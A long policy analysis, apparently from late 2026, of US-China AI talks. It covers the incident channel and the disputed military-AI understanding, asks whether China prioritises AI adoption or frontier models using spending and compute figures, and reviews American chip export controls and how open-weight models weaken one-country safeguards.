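The governments also agreed to "establish" the channel without setting a date or defining an incident. In New York, Bessent had suggested that an incident should be serious enough to affect national security, but the agreed text does not include that threshold. The Chinese may have rejected it, or the negotiators may have left it for later.

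Bessent described the channel differently in a speech on 10 November. He said either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The words "its models" make this channel narrower than the one in the September text. Under Bessent's version, China would warn Washington if a model escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, but it is less clear who should alert whom if a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it against an American hospital.

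According to a separate paragraph in the Chinese list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The paragraph doesn't mention AI, so military crises and AI incidents would apparently go through different channels. If an AI system on a warship caused a crisis, officials would have to decide which channel to use.

Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On the US side, Kratsios also supported it but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two sides sounded closest on misuse. Xi told Trump on 24 September that they could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use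 of AI", which is similar to Bessent's aim of keeping the strongest models away from criminals.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

In his November speech, Bessent forecast exchanges on model testing and human judgment, but these were only an American expectation. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

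Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of another APEC summit. Xi repeated his call for human control of AI and asked for more coordination against safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

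The Chinese readout doesn't confirm this, as neither the English version nor Xinhua's fuller Chinese one mentions military AI. Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to cover weapons, but both versions present it as his advice to Trump, and the joint results they report include only the action plan. The Chinese version names four officials who sat in with Xi, including He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and none of the four is from the armed forces.

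After the mismatch over Iran and North Korea in May, the military agreement is best described as an oral understanding that one side has reported. Bessent's account may still be accurate. Official readouts are short, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicise a military matter. China had also accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years before the reported agreement.

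Even Bessent's account leaves it unclear what the presidents agreed to. He began with "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the first.

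"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the presidents used in Lima. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target on a screen is involved in the decision, but few people would say the officer controls it. If Trump and Xi did agree on Bessent's broadest version, the agreement would go much further than the nuclear statement, and both defence ministries would have to rewrite orders to carry it out.

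It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue's November round in the last days of the month, and therefore who led it or what it produced. On 17 November the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reported. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption to Abiri's *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. The governments could also decide to count the Shenzhen summit as the November round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

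The date was the only part of the September agreement on AI that an outsider could easily check, though missing it would be a minor lapse by diplomatic standards. The trade talks have been more open. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which is negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

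### Why trade officials handle AI

It is somewhat unusual for a Treasury secretary to negotiate about runaway AI models, and more unusual for him to announce a rule for armies on a business channel. Neither government has published a full explanation for this arrangement. Part of the reason is probably that Bessent was already dealing with the danger Mythos posed to banks. Bessent also had a regular counterpart in He Lifeng. The New York meeting was the eighth round of their trade consultations, so the officials knew each other and had a reason to keep meeting.

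The trade channel is also fast. Bessent made his proposal on a Sunday, and by Friday night both governments had agreed on an incident channel. The Geneva talks produced nothing concrete, though they involved security officials and diplomats, who might seem better suited to the job. As a vice premier, He Lifeng can presumably get a decision more easily than the head of a foreign ministry department could.

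Trade deadlines also give AI officials chances to meet when nobody would have called a summit about AI alone. Trump and Xi have extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027, and they have to keep talking if they want to extend it again. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy could, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

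The same link could end the AI talks. If the truce collapsed, the trade consultations might stop, and the AI dialogue could stop too, just when the two governments trusted each other least. Either side could also withhold cooperation on AI to get a better deal on soybeans or rare earths. An incident channel is most useful in a crisis, so it shouldn't depend on how tariff talks are going.

Chinese negotiators are likely to raise American chip controls in these talks at some point. They regard the controls as part of AI safety, and they now discuss AI with the same US officials who handle trade restrictions. Greer kept the controls out of the New York talks, but the US Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

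Trade officials also lack the knowledge to judge an AI incident. They would need technical staff from American bodies such as CAISI and the NSA, and from China's Cyberspace Administration or a Chinese state laboratory. The governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Engineers would handle such exchanges, and Bessent and He could include them without moving the dialogue elsewhere.

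The biggest gap is military, because defence ministries don't normally take part in trade consultations. Bessent can report what the presidents said about autonomous weapons, but he has no authority over the Pentagon's rules.

### Principles, promises and duties

The table sorts the items from 2024 to 2026 into three kinds, according to how much they demand. A statement of principle describes how things ought to be, a promise to talk commits officials to a meeting or a line of contact, and a duty to act requires someone to do or stop doing something.

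| Date | Item | Kind | Who has put it on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | A meeting, with no agreed commitment | Both |
| November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement of principle | Both |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Promise to talk | China formally, American officials in interviews |
| September 2026 | The AI or SI dialogue, with another round by or in November | Promise to talk | Both |
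| September 2026 | The incident channel | Promise to set up a way to talk | Both |
| September 2026 | A military memorandum on crises, with no mention of AI | Promise to conclude a document | Both |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchanges on testing and human judgment | American expectation for the dialogue | United States only |
| 19 November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Statement of principle by Xi | China only |
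| 20 November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Statement of principle | United States only, in an interview |

None of the listed commitments requires either government to act on an AI model. The incident channel comes closest because the governments have to build it, but neither has publicly promised to use it. A government could stay silent about a serious incident without violating the text of the September agreement, although this would go against its spirit.

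China and the United States haven't agreed to limit the size or abilities of their models, run shared tests before release, admit inspectors, accept penalties for breaking commitments or set any rules for open-weight models. China hasn't publicly accepted Bessent's threshold for incidents or his agenda on testing, and the United States hasn't agreed to discuss chip controls as a safety issue.

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent hopes to do, would be a modest step in that direction. Each government could still ignore the methods, and Trump remains reluctant to add guardrails.

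Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the truce, and neither government has promised a result on AI. Stan reports that the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new AI commitment is therefore more likely to come from the presidents' own meeting than from the summit.

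## Is China aiming at adoption, at the frontier, or at both?

Beijing would lose fairly little by limiting its strongest models if it mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, since weaker models can do much of that work. But if it is racing to build the most capable AI in the world, it would be giving up its main goal.

The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The broader question of whether China wants frontier models at all matters more for an agreement. Officials might want such a model to defend power grids, yet have no opinion on whether AGI is near.

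The Chinese state and Chinese companies appear to have different aims. The central government puts adoption first, while the heads of several leading laboratories say they are building AGI. A state fund has invested in at least one of these laboratories.

### The case that adoption comes first

The State Council set AI Plus targets for how widely people use AI, but no comparable target for how capable Chinese models should be. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the technology writer Afra's column *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, noted that AGI isn't among the reasons given for the programme in the AI Plus document, and that relatively little of the document is about frontier AI.

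In September 2025, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, according to The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They saw current methods as a promising step that would probably fall short of AGI. China's top leaders had not made it a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. This was seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Some advisers may have changed their minds since, given that the Party's main theory journal had published writing about an "intelligence explosion" by November 2026.

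China also has no obvious crash programme to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI. Xi has praised the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era drive for nuclear weapons and a space programme. But by the time of that debate he had not ordered a similar drive for AGI, and the state had not pooled the country's scarce chips in one place.

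In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies are running different races, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. ByteDance and ZTE, for instance, have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and several Chinese firms are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots. At a Davos panel described in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, speakers broadly agreed that China treats AI as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy.

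Public documents are better evidence of what Beijing tells its officials to do than of everything it wants. A secret AGI project wouldn't appear in them, though it would need a huge amount of computing power, which is hard to hide.

### The case that China also wants the frontier

China's government has had frontier ambitions for years. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since 2020 Beijing has also had a state-backed research institute dedicated to general AI. Neither fact proves there is a race, because the 2017 goal covers applications as well as research, and governments fund many institutes with ambitious names.

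The companies are more explicit. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI now looked inevitable and was only a stage on the way to "artificial superintelligence". He described models first learning from people, then acting on their behalf, and finally improving themselves using data from the physical world. He said Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years. Yicai (2026) reported that in May 2026 he told investors spending over the next five years would far exceed that sum.

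Wu also has cloud computing to sell. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's column, thought Wu seemed sincere but that cloud growth and a rising share price probably explained more of the speech. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Wu Yongming: Returns on AI Computing Capex Are Highly Certain* (2026) reports that Wu told analysts in August 2026 that Alibaba would recover its AI computing investment within three years, and eventually perhaps within two. If he is right, the investment makes financial sense even without superintelligence.

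DeepSeek is harder to explain this way. In July 2026, a transcript of its founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors leaked. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript was genuine, and a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) said Bloomberg had not verified it either. In the selections translated by Momentum Works, Liang says he wants DeepSeek's next model to speed up work on the one after it. He says the first goal for its models is "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful". He treats selling access to models as a fallback in case technical progress stops.

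Other reports besides the leak support the claim that DeepSeek wants AGI. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed this goal to investors. When DeepSeek set out to double its staff, it said it wanted to be a "driving force" in creating AGI, according to Xu (2026) in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*. Yicai's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that one of the company's engineers said in November that it had released a piece of its software to help AGI arrive sooner.

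Zhipu has similar plans. In July 2026 Tang Jie, one of its founders, told staff that for two years the company would concentrate on long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance. Two days earlier Zhipu had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), and it intends to spend the money by the end of 2027, according to Zimubang's *The Chinese Company Most Like Anthropic Wants to Move "Three Mountains"* (2026). Tang's priorities included safety, but the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

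Both companies therefore want AI to help build better AI, a practice that some American lawmakers would like to ban. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that China is not close to achieving this first.

Chinese state money has gone to DeepSeek, a company whose declared purpose is AGI. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund took part in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, although Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". The fund was one of several investors, and Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan.

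The Chinese government also has a security reason to want strong models, whatever it thinks of AGI. One ChinaFile contributor says Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Mythos, and sees new urgency in China about building comparable offensive tools. If the best model finds software flaws first, a country a year behind may be defending itself against attacks it can't yet reproduce. Spreading ordinary AI through factories wouldn't fix that, and might give attackers more targets.

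### What the numbers show

Current figures on spending, computing power, model quality and use can test both cases. Several come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and models, including some from its *Geopolitics of AI*. The Alibaba figures come from TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) and an account on the Chinese portal Sina. The American spending plans come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), and the survey of firms from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

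| Measure | United States | China | How it is counted | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | Up to about $740 billion planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion) by Alibaba in April to June 2026 | Company accounts and forecasts | Much rented computing. It also includes some spending unrelated to AI |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Customs records and domestic production, by where the chips end up | Who uses the chips, and how well they work in practice |
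| Best models | At the frontier throughout | Seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 | Dates when models reached similar scores on Epoch AI's index | Models that companies keep to themselves |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 65% | 83% | A survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes | How much work the AI does |

If Alibaba spent at that quarter's pace for a year, it would spend about $40 billion, less than a fifth of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon plans for 2026. Alibaba is one of China's biggest AI spenders, so the national totals are far apart too. But Alibaba raised its capital spending by 75% in a quarter when its profit fell by 76%, so it is clearly willing to accept lower profits to build data centres. The spending alone doesn't show whether they will be used to train frontier models or to answer shoppers' questions.

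China's recorded 10% share of compute is probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because China publishes so little. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These estimates exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which was generally legal until Washington restricted it in November 2026. Even if China's true share were double the recorded one, the United States would still have several times as much compute.

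The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap is the best evidence against a hidden Chinese crash programme, since a project to overtake the United States would presumably need at least one site of comparable size.

### How many months behind?

The size of the model gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and the best American score was 147 in January and 153 in March. China is then five months behind measured from the January model, three months behind measured from the March model, and four months behind measured from a smooth line between the two. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the smooth line because new models arrive in jumps.

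Published estimates vary even more than that. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it has "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026), citing the same index, reported that Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. Stanford's researchers also warn that AI is outgrowing the benchmarks, and a small difference in score can hide a large difference in what a model can do.

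At the other end, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, according to minutes described in Zhang Yushuo’s *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was raising money for computing power, so he had a reason to stress what he lacked. But he has also seen DeepSeek’s unreleased models, which no benchmark company has seen. One ChinaFile contributor thinks the gap is widening.

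China's released models seem most likely to trail America's by roughly four to seven months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The true American lead is larger because American companies hold back some of their strongest models.

China has stayed close to the frontier for three years with little compute, and it probably would not have done so without some interest in the frontier. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's index, reported that Chinese companies produced 30 notable models and American companies 50. But staying close is easier than leading, partly because a follower can distil the leader's models and copy its ideas. The same ChinaFile contributor says Chinese laboratories all began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic made it central to self-improving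 AI. That looks like a strategy of following quickly, which would keep China near the frontier but never put it in the lead.

### Is China actually ahead on adoption?

Nobody has shown that China is ahead of the United States in adopting AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds that surveys disagree depending on what they count. In a 2024 survey, more Chinese than American organisations were using generative AI, but 24% of American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of Chinese ones.

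Estimates of individual use also differ. China's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of that year, compared with about 28% in the United States. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products, which fewer people use in China. CNNIC relies on what people report, and may count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. Both figures are also about a year old and may be out of date.

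Whichever figures are right, they are weak evidence of China's aims because they measure results. China's government could put adoption first and still be behind on it. Jeffrey Ding's work on China's weakness in spreading technology would predict such a lag.

### Choice or shortage?

China's officials were promoting the spread of digital technology long before they ran short of chips. The State Council launched "Internet Plus", which gave AI Plus its name, in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls on AI chips in October 2022. The preference for adoption is therefore real, and it would probably survive if the controls were lifted.

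The shortage has had more influence on the models themselves. Chan attributes China's approach to both necessity and government policy, and his examples of necessity are mostly technical. Chinese developers store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and they build models that run only a small part of the network for each word. According to the leaked minutes, the largest American models have roughly 800 billion active parameters (those used at each step), while China's best have tens of billions. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

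His remark suggests that money is a constraint too. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese laboratories would have to pay for them. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) reported that industry leaders were already lowering expectations about catching up.

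Adoption and frontier research can also help each other. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open models attract developers who improve them, which attracts more developers. By March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The two goals still compete for chips, because a chip can't train the next model while it is serving customers. Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. That allocation fits an adoption-first policy, since those companies serve many more users, but they also train frontier models. Liang also gave investors a simpler reason for the allocation. He said the big companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

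The chip shortage explains quite well why Chinese models are small and cheap to run, but not why the State Council wants AI agents throughout the economy, since that takes more chips.

### If chips became plentiful

If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a year, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock.

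If adoption is the priority, most of those chips would go to running models for customers. Prices would fall, hospitals and small factories would get better agents, and the largest training runs would grow only modestly. If Chinese companies want to compete at the frontier but are being held back, their training runs would grow first. DeepSeek would try to build models about ten times larger, and the gap would shrink towards the three to six months that Liang reportedly wants.

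In practice, China would use chips both to train models and to serve users, so the useful measure is the share that goes to training. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Imported chips might therefore go mostly to training while Huawei's chips serve users, in which case anyone who looked only at imports would overestimate China's interest in the frontier.

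After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would decide who led the world, would surely have accepted every chip on offer. So would one that cared only about adoption, since factories and clinics also need chips. The restriction suggests that Beijing puts independence from American suppliers ahead of quick gains in either adoption or frontier AI.

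China will take a long time to become independent in AI chips. Huawei expects to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, yet they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. This may explain why looser chip controls were still among Xi's top requests in September 2026, as Roytburg reported. Better access to memory and chipmaking equipment would help Huawei, whereas finished Nvidia chips would compete with Huawei's own.

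### The same test for the United States

American companies more easily meet the test for being in a race. Their leaders talk openly about AGI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman hopes AI will be able to build its own successor by 2028. They also have the money, and five of them owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the top frontier laboratories. The big cloud companies also use their chips to improve search, run other businesses' software and serve existing models. A large part of the $740 billion pays for this kind of diffusion. Observers in Beijing would be wrong to read the whole sum as spending on a race to superintelligence, just as observers in Washington would be wrong to assume that all of Alibaba's spending is for AGI.

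The US government spends little by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, mainly to develop defence uses for their models. Together the contracts are worth about a thousandth of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. Washington helps the companies far more through faster permits for data centres, support for exports and controls on chips. Its stated aim of "dominance" is clearer than anything in AI Plus, but the government relies on private companies to achieve it.

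In both countries, most of the ambition to build AGI comes from companies. Beijing has much more power than Washington to stop its companies. It halted the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, in 2020 and fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion after a cybersecurity investigation. If Beijing decided to limit frontier models, Liang's ambitions probably wouldn't prevent it.

### What would settle the question

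Some of the following evidence may become public within a year or two, and some would require China to disclose more than it does now.

- **The largest training runs.** If China's supply of chips doubled and its biggest training runs grew much faster than its services to customers, the frontier case would be much stronger. The fair comparison is with the American split between the two uses.
- **Who gets scarce chips.** Beijing could tell Huawei to supply one or two laboratories before the cloud companies that serve ordinary users. Liang complained that China has too many companies building the same kind of model, so a government in a hurry would probably merge some of them or pool their chips.
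- **Import rules with an exception.** If officials kept foreign chips away from most buyers but let AGI laboratories have as many as they could afford, protecting Huawei would no longer be a sufficient explanation.
- **The fate of open weights.** An order to keep the strongest models secret would suggest that Beijing had come to value a lead over the spread of the technology. If a company did this without an order, it might simply need the revenue.
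- **Targets for capability.** A national goal for model performance or AI research, with money attached and officials answerable for it, would matter more than another speech about AGI.
- **The answer to a fair offer.** China dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier, but a better test would be a limit that bound the American leaders first and left industrial uses alone. If adoption really is what China wants, its government would have little to lose by accepting.

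## Does protecting the American lead make AI safer?

The US government hasn't offered to limit American laboratories first. Its policy is closer to the opposite, which is to protect the lead now and use it to make AI safer. The reasoning has three parts:

1. The strongest models are American, so American companies and officials can decide who uses them and with what safeguards.
2. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Export controls keep them short, which preserves the lead.
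3. If China is behind and can't expect to catch up, it has more reason to accept limits on AI, so the lead gives Washington bargaining power.

These claims can come apart. Chip controls might slow Chinese laboratories a great deal and still leave Beijing unwilling to bargain.

Critics reply that the controls lead Beijing to see "safety" as another word for containment. The controls also push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, and once China can make enough good chips, Washington will have little left to withhold. In the meantime, a Chinese company that has already lost access to American chips and models has less to lose by ignoring American requests. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like AGI wins.

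Deciding who may use Anthropic's Mythos model can look different from Washington and Beijing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, reports that Anthropic's programme for repairing software with Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026. None of the original participants was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. To an American official, this was a guardrail, but a Chinese bank that ran the same software as the participants faced the same risk and could not use Mythos to repair it.

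### The controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

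The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused to license the H200 for China until January 2026, when it carried out Trump's decision to let approved customers buy it. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge each application individually if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

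The US government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. This suggests that the policy is motivated by revenue and trade bargaining as well as security.

Until November, Chinese companies could avoid much of this by renting chips in other countries. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H200s, which is few for a laboratory that trains frontier models. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February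 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that another exemption covers recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose videos for its users, but it can't freely rent them to train a large language model.

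| What a Chinese company wants | American rule |
| --- | --- |
| Less powerful chips that Nvidia designed to comply, such as the RTX Pro 5500 | Sales allowed |
| H200s, or AMD's similar MI325X, in China | Licence, judged case by case |
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| More than 12 million TPP of rented computing abroad | The data centre's suppliers need a licence |

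Washington has applied export controls to models too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July officials had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The November rule, by contrast, loosened controls on paper by abolishing a category that the Biden administration had created to control exports of model weights.

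The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). So Bessent's department helps draft restrictions on Chinese computing power while he leads the AI talks with China. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese official who suspects that the safety talks are a cover for containment could cite these facts as strong evidence, though they don't prove it.

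### What the controls have done so far

The November rule seems likely to slow at least some Chinese laboratories. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies whose flagship models have stalled.

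Suppose each Moonshot release matches the best American model of five months earlier. Doubling the time between releases from six months to 12 would increase Moonshot's lag just before its next release from 11 months to 17. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the national gap would grow less than Moonshot's own.

Unnamed people made these forecasts only a week after the rule took effect. Chinese companies may also find ways to get better performance from fewer resources. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models with two to three trillion.

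Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, though the low number of imports is often attributed to weak demand. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

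Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200 generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For much of 2026, then, Beijing restricted the supply of H200s more tightly than Washington did.

This supports the critics in one respect. Beijing put independence from American suppliers ahead of its companies' need for chips. In July officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. However, Beijing wanted an independent chip industry well before the American controls began, so the controls only strengthened this aim.

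It is less clear that the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. That guarantees Huawei customers and money for research, but a company can dominate a market while supplying far less than it needs. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and other American controls limit its access to chipmaking machines. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. The United States will probably keep its leverage over chips for several more years.

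Some banned chips also reach Chinese companies despite the controls. In July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In October, sellers in mainland China were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each. In November, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The government's limit is much stricter, because a cloud company could meet Nvidia's condition and still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese laboratories.

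### Why guardrails in one country leak

Suppose an American company builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws and lets only selected defenders use it. The restriction works as long as nobody else offers the same ability. Once a developer anywhere publishes an equally capable open-weight model, a criminal can download it and remove its safeguards, and the restriction then mainly affects the company's own customers.

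Safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse by roughly as long as the best open model lags behind the best closed one. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated this lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025.

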